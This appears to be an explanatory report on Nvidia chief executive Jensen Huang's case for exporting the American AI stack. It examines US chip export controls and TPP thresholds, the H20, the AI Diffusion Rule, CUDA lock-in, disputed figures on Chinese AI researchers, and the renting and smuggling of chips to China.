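# Jensen Huang's case for exporting the American AI stack worldwide

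## Nvidia, the AI stack and US chip export controls

Jensen Huang is the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips that run advanced AI. He argues that the United States will win its AI race with China if the whole world, China included, builds its AI on the American AI stack. This stack consists of American chips, the software that programs them, data centres, models and applications. US policy has often conflicted with this approach. Since October 2022 the government has restricted sales of the strongest AI chips to China, arguing that they would help the Chinese armed forces, and in 2023 it extended the licensing rules to dozens of other countries. Huang, whose company loses sales because of these restrictions, thinks they hand markets to Chinese competitors.

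### What Nvidia sells

Huang, Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem founded Nvidia in 1993 to make graphics chips for PC games, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In 1999 the company released the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Drawing an image requires the same simple calculation for millions of pixels, so a GPU has thousands of small processing units that work at once, while an ordinary processor has a few fast ones. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise objects in photos, and Nvidia began shifting its investment towards AI.

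Nvidia's chips suit AI closely because a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, is a huge collection of numbers called parameters, and training and using it consist mostly of multiplying and adding. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and a text of 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do roughly 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At the practical rate, one H100 would need about 475 years to train the model, and 5,000 would need about five weeks if the links between them were fast enough to keep them all busy.

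Running a finished model makes different demands on a chip than training one. The chip has to fetch parameters from memory for every token of an answer, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. This is why AI chips use expensive high-bandwidth memory, which is in short supply. Only a few companies can manufacture such chips. Nvidia designs its own and relies on overseas partners, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. Its newest product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a cabinet that connects 72 GPUs with the processors, switches and cables they need.

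CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for programming these chips. It is about twenty years old, and Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of Huang's March 2026 keynote has a chapter on the anniversary. A programmer writes in an extended version of an ordinary language such as C++, and CUDA spreads the work over the chip's thousands of units. Libraries built on CUDA provide ready-made routines, such as matrix multiplication, which Nvidia's engineers tune for each new generation of chip. Most AI researchers never write CUDA code. They work in Python with a framework such as PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's libraries for them.

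Code written for Nvidia's CUDA platform must be translated to run on other companies' chips. Translation tools exist, and PyTorch also runs on chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, and Huawei, its main Chinese one. But a team that switches has to rewrite its custom code, tune everything again for speed and learn new debugging tools. This difficulty of leaving a platform is called lock-in, and Huang's claim that developers decide which platform becomes the standard relies on it.

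### The five layers

Huang describes the AI industry as a five-layer cake. PC Gamer's *'In China we have now dropped to zero'* lists the layers, from the bottom up, as energy, chips, infrastructure such as data centres, models, and applications. In *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, Huang (2026) compares AI to electricity and the internet and predicts that every country will build it. According to Nvidia's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*, he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that the largest economic benefit is in the top layer, where hospitals, banks and factories use AI. He also urged countries to develop their own AI from their own language and culture, which they can do while still buying all their chips from Nvidia.

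Nvidia earns its money in the second layer and in the computing equipment part of the third (cabinets, networks and the software that runs them). It has also been moving into the neighbouring layers, mostly to make sure that customers can buy its chips. In its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) disclosed guarantees, capped at $105 billion, on lease and power payments for a data-centre campus in Ohio. OpenAI will rent the campus, which will house only Nvidia's computing equipment, with limited exceptions. Nvidia also held $99 billion of equity investments in companies around it. It has a similar interest in the model layer. It told investors that it expects freely available models to promote the use of its products worldwide, and that demand could fall if those models ran mainly on competitors' platforms.

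The energy layer hardly figures in the argument for exporting the AI stack, because a buyer in Riyadh or Jakarta supplies its own electricity. It is also the layer in which Huang thinks the United States is weak. In the Associated Press interview for *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump* (Boak, 2026), he said the country is "woefully behind in energy production".

### How the export controls worked up to 2024

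An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a given country or buyer. Sellers of AI chips get it from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. BIS keeps a list of controlled items with technical thresholds for each. A seller must apply for a licence if its chip meets the thresholds and the rule covers the destination. BIS then judges the application under a previously announced policy, which may be a presumption of approval, under which it normally grants the licence, a presumption of denial, under which it normally refuses, or case-by-case review. The rules also cover chips made in Taiwan, because the United States claims authority over certain foreign-made goods whose production depends on American technology or software.

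On 7 October 2022 BIS applied these export controls to AI chips bound for China. It said it wanted to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance. A year later it explained that it feared in particular that advanced AI models would improve the design and use of weapons (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it both calculated fast enough and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS included the data-exchange criterion to target the large linked clusters needed for training.

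It also left an opening for Nvidia, which slowed the links between chips to 400 gigabytes a second on its two leading data-centre chips, the A100 and H100, and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. Each did its main AI arithmetic as fast as the original.

In October 2023 BIS closed the opening by dropping the test of link speed. What remained was total processing performance, or TPP:

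TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can do per second. It is multiplied by 2 because each step is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Chip makers usually advertise a speed that already counts these separately, so in practice one multiplies the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length. If a chip has a faster mode that skips zeros in the data, the calculation uses the speed without that mode.

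Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second for the H100, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At sixteen bits the chip runs half as fast but the bit length doubles, so the result is the same. Multiplying by bit length is meant to stop a maker from raising or lowering a chip's score by quoting its speed at another precision. The table applies the same calculation to Nvidia's published specifications for three chips that matter to the later dispute.

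| Chip | Eight-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4.8 |

The 2023 rule required a licence for data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. To stop buyers from assembling the same power out of many small chips, BIS also added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Below 4,800, the lowest tier of control began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

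Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. Its silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, giving it a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. These figures strongly suggest that Nvidia designed the chip around the regulation's limits, and the company did not hide this. *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang warns of a ‘tremendous loss’* (Lim, 2025) describes the H20 as a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. The motive was commercial. A chip just under the thresholds needed no licence, so Nvidia could keep selling to Chinese customers, and those customers could keep working in CUDA.

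The H20's disadvantage against the H100 depends on the task. A developer would need about 33,000 H20s to match 5,000 H100s for the training run worked out above, and would have to house, power and connect all of them. The gap is much smaller for answering users' questions, because the H20 has faster memory than the H100. TPP does not measure memory, so the H200 has the same TPP as the H100 even though its memory makes it a better chip.

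The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to some forty more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, partly to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. BIS set a presumption of approval for most of these countries and a presumption of denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of the embargoed countries could not get the presumption of approval by ordering chips for a data centre elsewhere. BIS also created an exception for certain chips, which exporters may ship if they notify BIS and it does not object.

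An early version of Huang's complaint appears in the record of that rule. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the 2022 controls were too broad and that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American companies. BIS answered that it shared the concern about controls the United States imposes alone and meant to keep them as narrow as its security aims allowed. It did not provide the key estimate of how fast Chinese makers might fill the gap.

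In December 2024 BIS began controlling exports of high-bandwidth memory sold as a separate product. The H20 still needed no licence when the Biden administration, days before leaving office, issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which applied licensing worldwide.

### Nvidia's stake in the outcome

In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice the figure of a year earlier, and a net profit of $65.3 billion. Data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion of the revenue. Nvidia's revenue for the whole of fiscal year 2026, which ended in January 2026, was $215.9 billion.

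Roughly a third of Nvidia's sales are foreign on paper, but that figure doesn't show where the chips are. Nvidia attributes 48% of its revenue in fiscal 2024 to customers with headquarters outside the United States, 41% in fiscal 2025 and 31% in fiscal 2026. The share was 38% in the quarter to July 2026 and 30% for the half-year. These figures are based on the direct buyer's headquarters, and many direct buyers are Taiwanese firms that build servers for others. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in fiscal 2026 was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. Conversely, sales to American cloud companies count as domestic even when the chips go into data centres abroad.

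Nvidia told investors that shipments to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the July quarter. In May 2025, Huang told CNBC that China would probably be a $50 billion market in "the next couple or three years" and that missing it would be a tremendous loss for an American company.

Huang's $50 billion figure is for the whole Chinese market, which Nvidia would have to share with Huawei and others. It equals 23% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026 and less than half of what the company now takes in a single quarter, so Nvidia has prospered without it. At the company's usual gross margin of about 75%, sales of $50 billion would still leave some $37 billion before operating costs and tax. But Nvidia reports that it cannot get enough supply of its current systems, so where Chinese orders competed for the same factory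 capacity or memory, lost sales elsewhere would offset part of the gain. Huang's interest in the Chinese market is therefore real, but for now smaller than the $50 billion figure suggests. It may be larger over the long run if Chinese chip makers grow by meeting the demand that Nvidia cannot serve and then compete with it in other countries.

Huang has been able to put his case directly to President Donald Trump. The two met at the White House on 31 January 2025, while the administration was preparing tariffs on chips and looking into whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had got around the export controls, Fortune (2025) reported. They had dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, later that year. By October, Huang was describing calls from the president that always came at 10:30 p.m. Washington time, according to Axios' *Trump looms large over Nvidia conference* (2025). They discussed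 export controls in person on 3 December 2025, Huang told reporters, according to Fortune (2025).

Huang's access to the White House has had limits. Semafor reported that in May 2026 the White House first left him off the president's trip to Beijing, where his presence risked a quarrel with Republicans who wanted a harder line on China, but that he boarded Air Force One after press reports about the omission. Democrats objected to his closeness to the president. Boak recounts Senator Elizabeth Warren's complaint that Huang had time for "a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago" but not for a Senate committee. Huang did testify publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, a few weeks after he had resigned as chief executive and then returned to the post.

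## How Huang's argument works, and the claim about Chinese researchers

Huang makes his case mostly in interviews, a piece at a time. Put in order, the pieces form an argument of five steps.

1. A platform wins by winning developers, the people who write software for it. "The first job of any platform is to win all developers," Huang said in an interview of 14 July 2025, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed.
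2. About half of them are Chinese. In the same interview he put 50% of the world's AI developers in China. On 3 December 2025 he said that 50% of AI researchers "are Chinese", according to CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), the transcript of an event at a Washington think tank.
3. Developers improve the platform they use. On Nvidia's earnings call of 28 May 2025, The Decoder reported, he said that America wins when Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen run best on American infrastructure, because their use brings feedback and improvement to US platforms.
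4. The platform with the most users becomes the world standard. "The more your technology is everywhere, the more developers you're going to have," he said in July 2025, adding that more developers in turn spread the technology.
5. The country that owns the standard leads in AI. At CSIS in December 2025 he called the world's reliance on American technology a strength that helps keep the United States safe.

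The loop between users and developers is familiar in computing. Programmers want many people to be able to run what they write, so they look first at the installed base, meaning the machines already in use. Lockwood's *From Jensen Huang* quotes Huang saying on Lex Fridman's podcast that developers come to a platform "because the install base is large". Each new program then gives buyers another reason to choose the same machines. The loop would work just as well for Huawei if its chips had the most users. At CSIS, Huang predicted that Chinese researchers without access to Nvidia would build a complete stack of their own and export it as fast as they could.

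Huang's historical example is 5G. He said at CSIS that Huawei had a billion phone users at home to itself, grew large by serving them, and then exported to the countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. This is reasonable evidence that a protected home market can give a company the scale to export, but weak evidence about developers, because 5G doesn't tie programmers to one maker as CUDA does. Every maker's 5G equipment follows the same international specifications, and someone writing a phone app need not know whose antennas will carry the data.

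### The dollar and the 90%

Huang explains the value of a standard by comparing it to the dollar. In July 2025 he said he wanted the American AI stack to be the global standard "just as the American dollar is the global standard". TMTPost's *Nvidia's Huang Says U.S. Tech Stack Should Be Global Standard* (2025) reports that he repeated the comparison that August and included China in it.

The comparison with the dollar works well for explaining why a standard persists. Companies outside the United States invoice and borrow in dollars because their suppliers and lenders do, and none of them gains much by switching alone. A team whose collaborators, code libraries and job applicants all use CUDA has a similar reason to keep using it.

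The comparison with the dollar works less well for the power that a standard gives the country behind it. A dollar payment between two foreign banks usually passes through a bank in the United States, so Washington can block it, and American financial sanctions depend on this. A chip already installed in a data centre in Jakarta keeps working regardless of what Washington decides. The United States could refuse to supply new chips, repairs or software updates, which would hurt the customer over several years, but each refusal would give other customers a reason to find a second supplier. Rented computing is more like the dollar, because an American cloud company can close a customer's account the same day.

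In All-In's *Jensen Huang LIVE* (2026), a podcast episode of 19 March 2026, Huang imagined the American stack as "90% of the world" and said "I would love that", according to a machine transcript. He feared that the alternative was a repeat of what happened with solar panels, rare earths, magnets, motors and telecommunications. Six days later, *Nvidia as a Pillar of the American Tech Stack* (Tews, 2026) presented the 90% as Huang's goal. Huang had expressed it as a wish, gave no date, and did not specify whether he meant chips sold, computing power or users.

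On almost any measure, a 90% share of the world market is hard to reach without China. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that China is about 40% of the world's technology industry. If China also made up 40% of the AI chip market, American companies that made every sale outside China would have 60% of the world market, and they would need three quarters of the Chinese market to reach 90%. They could reach 90% without China only if it made up a tenth or less of the world market.

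### Are half of the world's AI researchers Chinese?

Huang has applied the 50% figure to different groups. In July 2025 and April 2026 he said that half of AI developers are in China, and in October 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he said the same of AI researchers. At CSIS that December, he said that half of AI researchers are Chinese, without saying where they work. In the April interview he told Patel, within two sentences, that most researchers in the AI labs are Chinese and that "they", meaning China, "have 50% of the world's AI researchers". A researcher from Wuhan who works for OpenAI in San Francisco would count toward the first claim but not the second. Huang named no source at CSIS or in either podcast interview.

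The best-known count that comes close to half is several years old. The think tank MacroPolo sampled authors with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, in 2022 and treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field. It assigned each author to the country where they earned their first university degree and separately recorded where they worked. In July 2025, the research-data company Digital Science counted AI papers by the location of the authors' institutions. GitHub, the American site where programmers store and share code, ranks countries each year by number of developers, whether or not they work on AI.

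| Who or what the count covers | How it assigns a country | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Leading conference authors, 2022 | First degree | 47% |
| Leading conference authors, 2022 | Workplace | 28% (United States: 42%) |
| AI papers, 2024 | Authors' institutions | As many as the US, UK and EU together |
| Citations of AI papers, 2024 | Authors' institutions | Just over 40% |
| All developers on GitHub, 2025 | Location | Third, behind the US and India |

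Only the count by first degree gives roughly half of a worldwide total. China's half of the papers is a share of the output of four regions, which exclude India, Japan and South Korea, among others. Papers are also an imperfect measure of the number of researchers. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish much of their research, so counting papers understates the American share. China ranks third on GitHub, so it cannot have more than a third of the developers there, but that ranking probably understates China because many of its programmers use domestic sites.

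"Half are Chinese" is therefore a fair description of where leading researchers took their first degrees, at least in 2022. None of these counts supports the stronger claim that half work in China. The share working there may well have risen since 2022, but it would have had to rise a long way to reach half.

The difference matters because export controls restrict sales to particular countries. If 47% of leading researchers came from China and 28% of all leading researchers worked there, then at least two fifths of the Chinese group worked somewhere else, mostly in the United States. Those people can use American chips regardless of what Washington lets Nvidia sell in China. Most seem to stay. The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. On the May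 2025 call Huang warned that export controls should not "drive half of the world's AI talent to rivals", but the controls can't do that to researchers working in the United States.

This reduces the potential loss but doesn't eliminate it. A platform company would be foolish to write off a quarter or a third of the best people in its field. Many of those in China have no other tie to the United States. A 2025 study by researchers at Stanford and its Hoover Institution found that more than half of the people named on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China. American technology can influence them only through the tools they use at home, as Huang argues. For Chinese researchers who might still move, immigration policy probably matters more than chip sales. Huang said in July 2025 that the United States was still the best place in the world for immigrants.

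### How hard it is to leave CUDA

Winning developers is worth more if they stay, and in the first part of the April interview, Huang gave several reasons why they do (The Transcript Desk, *Jensen Huang*). CUDA has been used so much that programmers whose code fails can usually assume the mistake is in their new code rather than in Nvidia's. Several hundred million Nvidia GPUs are in use, and every large cloud company rents them out, so a finished program runs almost anywhere. Nvidia also sends engineers to the AI labs, and he said they often double the speed of a customer's software.

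Frameworks such as PyTorch weaken this hold because they call the maker's routines for whichever chip holds the data. An ordinary model can therefore move from Nvidia to AMD chips with few changes to its own code.

The work below the framework is harder to move to another chip. To make a model faster, engineers write kernels, small programs that control the chip's processing units directly. A typical kernel merges several steps into one so that intermediate results don't have to travel to the slower main memory. A kernel written in CUDA for the H100 relies on that chip's memory sizes and special instructions, so another chip needs a new version. Triton, a kernel language that came out of OpenAI, can produce code for several makers' chips, but engineers still have to tune the result for each. Large training runs also tie developers to Nvidia, because thousands of chips have to exchange data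 through communication software that Nvidia wrote for its own hardware.

Some developers are thus more locked in than others. Patel pointed out that five big cloud companies provide about 60% of Nvidia's revenue and can afford to write their own kernels. He added that Claude and Gemini, two of the leading models, were arguably trained on Google's chips. Huang replied that Anthropic, which makes Claude, is a single case and accounts for all the growth of Google's and Amazon's chips. But even a single case shows that a leading lab can move off Nvidia's chips. A five-person university group would lose months making the same move and gain far less, so it stays with Nvidia.

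Patel also suggested that AI itself could loosen the tie. AI systems learn quickly on tasks with clear feedback, and a kernel's output and speed are both easy to check. Huang answered that Nvidia already uses AI heavily to write its kernels and expects customers to need its expertise for quite some time. They may, but making kernels easier to write helps Nvidia's rivals more, because they lack the mature collection Nvidia already has.

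Patel's sharpest objection was that Chinese developers might buy Nvidia's chips now and leave later. Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China, he said, but Chinese makers still came to dominate both markets. Huang replied, "We are not a car." Drivers can change brands from one day to the next, he said, but the software ecosystems around x86 and Arm, the two main families of ordinary processors, are hard to replace because most people don't want to spend the time and energy. He called the expectation of defeat a "loser attitude" and said that the market might be lost but he saw no reason to concede it.

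His examples support him only in part. The x86 family has kept most of the PC market for decades, but from 2020 Apple moved its Macs from x86 to its own Arm-based chips and gave users software that translated their old programs. A buyer that is large and determined enough can switch despite the difficulty. China's government is such a buyer, and it can also order others to switch. Huang joked at CSIS that Nvidia was probably the first company to be banned from a market by both sides. Lock-in slows down developers who are free to choose, but it offers less protection when a government makes the decision.

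### What a chip standard gives over models

DeepSeek is the obvious test case, because the company is Chinese, built its models on Nvidia chips and published them for anyone to use. Huang has called DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips a gift. His reasoning, as he told Patel, is that developers adapt a model to the chips they have, so people who download it elsewhere get the best results on the same chips. He said a customer in the Middle East without a team of specialists will buy whatever works out of the box. He also said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek came out on Huawei's chips first.

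Patel objected that American labs already run their models on several makers' chips. Huang conceded this was possible but said "a lot of work has to go into it". Both can be right, since the labs have the engineers for that work and many customers in poorer countries do not. Nvidia's advantage is then speed and convenience. It is worth a lot of money, but a better or cheaper chip could overcome it.

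It does not include control over the model. A published model is a file of numbers, and neither Nvidia nor the US government can recall the copies or decide what people do with them. Patel pressed this point using the example of Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic held back in April 2026 because it could find serious flaws in widely used software. He asked Huang to suppose that a Chinese company had reached that level first, using Nvidia hardware. "It's not good," Huang answered. "So let's not let it happen." When Patel asked how building on American technology would prevent attacks using such a model, Huang said there was "no guarantee either way".

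The last step of the argument depends on what leading in AI means. If it means that American companies earn the most from chips and set the technical standards others build on, a worldwide chip standard is almost leadership by definition. But the standard does not ensure that the United States has the most capable models before China does, if that is what leading means, and the chips that spread it may help a Chinese lab catch up. Huang answers that the United States has to win all five layers of the industry, and he told Patel that he saw no reason for chip companies to give up a market for the benefit of the model layer.

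### The three principles of December 2026

Huang gave the case a shorter form for the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He was on the defensive: senators from both parties questioned him about the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, as Hendrix reported in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) he set out three principles:

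1. The United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.
2. America should always get the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than any other country.
3. Open models, which anyone can download and adapt, are important to America's freedom to innovate and help researchers to examine and improve AI, including its safety.

The first states the conclusion of the 2025 argument without its premises. Huang left out the race for developers, the dollar, and the claim that half of the world's researchers are Chinese.

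The promise to put American buyers first developed over about a year. In July 2025 Huang wanted to maximise the spread of the American stack worldwide. By December 2025, at CSIS, he had put two conditions ahead of that goal: keeping sensitive technology from adversaries, and giving American companies "the best and first". He added quantity in April 2026, telling Patel, "We should always be first and we should always have more", and the Senate statement made this a principle.

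The principle would restrict exports less than it might seem to. "First" allows Nvidia to sell a generation of chips abroad once American customers have had the chance to buy it. Huang told Patel that the United States has a hundred times as much computing power as anywhere else, although in the same interview he called China's computing power enormous. If the hundredfold figure is right, "more" is easy to satisfy, and China's computing power could grow many times over without breaking the rule. The principle would have the most effect during a shortage, when a chip sold to a foreign customer is one that an American company cannot have.

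Huang's 2025 argument also included open models, but in a different role. At CSIS, he said that start-ups and universities cannot do without them and that China was "well ahead" in the field. In July 2026 he went further and said that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese open models, according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). To the senators, he defended open models as a matter of American freedom and did not mention that many of the best are Chinese.

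The largest change is in what Huang asked for. At CSIS he urged the United States to compete for the Chinese market. In the Senate statement he did not ask to sell there, wrote that the government sets policy and Nvidia must comply, and admitted that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" his company's place in geopolitics.

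## The AI Diffusion Rule and exports to the rest of the world

Both major American parties want other countries to use American technology, so Huang's argument should have met little resistance outside China. But the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences worldwide for the most powerful AI chips and limited how many of them most countries could buy.

### How the rule would have worked

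Training the largest AI models takes thousands of linked chips, so a government that controls where large clusters are built has some control over who can train such models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the rule, is based on this idea. Its licence requirement covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, the threshold set in 2023, along with some smaller but denser chips. A buyer's obligations depended on where it was located and where it had its headquarters.

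Eighteen allies kept nearly unrestricted access. The group included ten of the European Union's 27 members: Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight allies were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A company located and headquartered within this group needed no licence, but it had to certify, among other things, that it would not rent out enough computing power for companies from outside the group to train the most advanced models.

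BIS kept its presumption of denial for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 of these, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Every other country, including India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland, could install chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million by the end of 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit comes to 49,899 H100s, which is close to the 50,000 "advanced GPUs" in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). BIS would normally approve licences up to the limit and refuse them beyond it. A government that aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy could have its limit doubled.

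| Who could buy | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Any one buyer, small orders, per year | 26.9 million | 1,699 |
| A country's ordinary buyers together, to the end of 2027 | 790 million | 49,899 |
| The same, after an agreement with Washington | 1.58 billion | 99,798 |
| An approved national operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 39,982 |
| An approved national operator, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 319,859 |

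The country limit was less strict than it appeared because some purchases did not count towards it. Small orders were exempt and needed no licence. Purchases by data-centre operators were also exempt if the operator met BIS's security standards and won its approval as a national operator. Several national operators could work in one country, each with its own allowance, so three in Malaysia could together have had almost a million H100s by 2027.

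Companies from the United States and the eighteen allies could apply for a wider approval to build data centres in most of the world. Approved companies could put up to 25% of their AI computing power outside the allied group, with no more than 7% in any one country. A cloud company with a million H100s could have placed up to 70,000 in Malaysia. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. BIS wrote that it wanted the country limits to encourage buyers to seek approved status, which would let it set conditions.

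The rule also put a new control on model weights, the parameters that a model learns in training. It covered unpublished models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. BIS would normally have refused to allow exports of their weights to countries outside the allied group, except to secure facilities of American and allied companies. The rule exempted published weights, as well as closed models weaker than the best published one, since anyone could already download the better model.

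At practical speeds, 50,000 H100s need about two months to perform 10²⁶ operations. A country that put its whole ordinary allowance in one cluster would therefore have had just enough computing power to train a model at the threshold. BIS expected the leading models to need larger clusters soon, and it set the allowances for approved national operators about twelve months behind what it thought the most advanced models would need.

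### Nvidia's objections

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice-president of government affairs, attacked the rule in a statement before Biden left office. He first complained that the administration had drafted more than 200 pages in secret, without proper legislative review. The White House said it had held ten months of discussions with industry, allied governments and members of Congress from both parties. Both accounts may be true, since officials can consult widely without showing anyone a draft. Congress did not vote on the rule, but it had given the executive branch the power to write such rules in a 2018 export control law. BIS allowed 120 days for comments before most of the requirements applied.

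Finkle also said that the rule would control technology already found in ordinary gaming PCs. Its definition of a controlled chip does cover Nvidia's fastest gaming cards. But BIS widened an existing exception so that sellers could ship chips without a licence to any country outside the embargoed group, provided the chips were not designed or marketed for data centres. Finkle did not mention this exception, which resolves most of the complaint.

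He had a stronger case when he accused the administration of trying to "rig market outcomes". The limits would have favored large American cloud companies, which could spread chips across many countries under one approval, over a local operator in Jakarta or Warsaw that had to apply for its own. BIS had a security reason for this, because it can supervise a few large companies more easily than hundreds of small ones, but the commercial effect would have been the same.

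Finkle went too far in saying that the rule would "do nothing" for security. BIS pointed to reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was needed. With a worldwide licence requirement, BIS would at least have known who was buying the chips and where they were going. It is harder to say whether that was worth the paperwork and the offence to friendly governments.

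His last objection, that the rule would weaken American competitiveness, is closest to Huang's own argument. Its strength depends on what a buyer does when it reaches its limit. A buyer with no other supplier waits or accepts American security conditions, but if Huawei can supply it, the United States loses a customer and perhaps, because of lock-in, that customer's later orders too.

The Biden administration shared Huang's goal, and the same White House document called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". They disagreed about how to achieve it. The administration wanted to use access to American chips to obtain security commitments, while Nvidia wanted to sell first and let the platform spread. The administration's approach depends on the lock-in Huang describes, because customers accept conditions only when switching platforms is hard. It works least well on countries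 that have built little so far and can still choose a platform freely, as many of the countries under the limit could.

In May 2025, after BIS had abandoned the rule, Huang told reporters at the Computex trade fair in Taipei that the rule's basic assumptions had proved wrong. He said Washington should be trying to spread American AI technology faster.

### Abandoned in 2025, removed in 2026

Companies would have had to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. Shortly before that date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, told its enforcement officials not to apply it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. But the rule remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally removed most of it. In the meantime, companies could not be sure which provisions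 still applied.

Meanwhile, the Trump administration turned from limiting exports to promoting them. On 23 July 2025 the president ordered the creation of an American AI Exports Program. The order's title, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", is nearly Huang's own phrase. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* recounts that the Commerce Department launched the program on 21 October to choose and promote "full-stack" packages of hardware, models and applications. CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime* describes a later step, a menu of priority packages for the government to promote to allies.

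A group of companies offering a package needs an American lead member, and the programme presumes that 51% of the hardware content is American, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the terms. In return, the government may introduce the group to foreign governments, prioritise its licence applications and refer it for federal finance, but it does not guarantee approval or contracts.

So far the programme has produced terms and offers of help, which do not show that it has placed more American technology abroad than companies would have sold anyway. Nvidia hardly needs help finding customers while it cannot meet demand. American makers of models and applications may benefit more from the programme, because their foreign customers can easily choose free Chinese models.

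### Renting chips and smuggling them

Data centres multiplied in Malaysia and nearby countries during these years, especially in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and Chinese companies became important customers. A local company lawfully imports Nvidia servers and rents them to a Chinese company, which sends its code and data over the internet, trains a model and downloads the weights. The chips never enter China. Before November 2026, such remote access was widely treated as legal because the export rules restricted who could receive a chip but did much less to restrict who could use one remotely.

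Remote access gives Huang much of what he wants from the Chinese market. Chinese developers keep writing for CUDA and Nvidia still makes money, while the hardware stays in a country where Washington has more influence. But it also gives Chinese labs the computing power that the controls are meant to deny them. A model trained in Johor is as capable as one trained in Beijing on the same chips, and its developer can transfer it to China within a few hours.

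Diversion occurs when someone buys chips by lying about who will use them, then illegally ships them to a buyer who is barred from having them. In May 2025, Huang said that there was no evidence of diversion and that Nvidia's biggest systems, at nearly two tons, were hard to smuggle. That December, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Some diversion therefore certainly occurs, and the dispute is about how much.

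*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the highest recent estimate of the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China, at more than 1.5 gigawatts. If each H100 accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million H100s, or twenty times the old country limit. Part of the evidence is public trade data. China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China, because Taiwan lists the country it ships to and China lists the country where the goods were made. A server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears in Taiwan's data as an export to Malaysia and in China's as an import from Taiwan.

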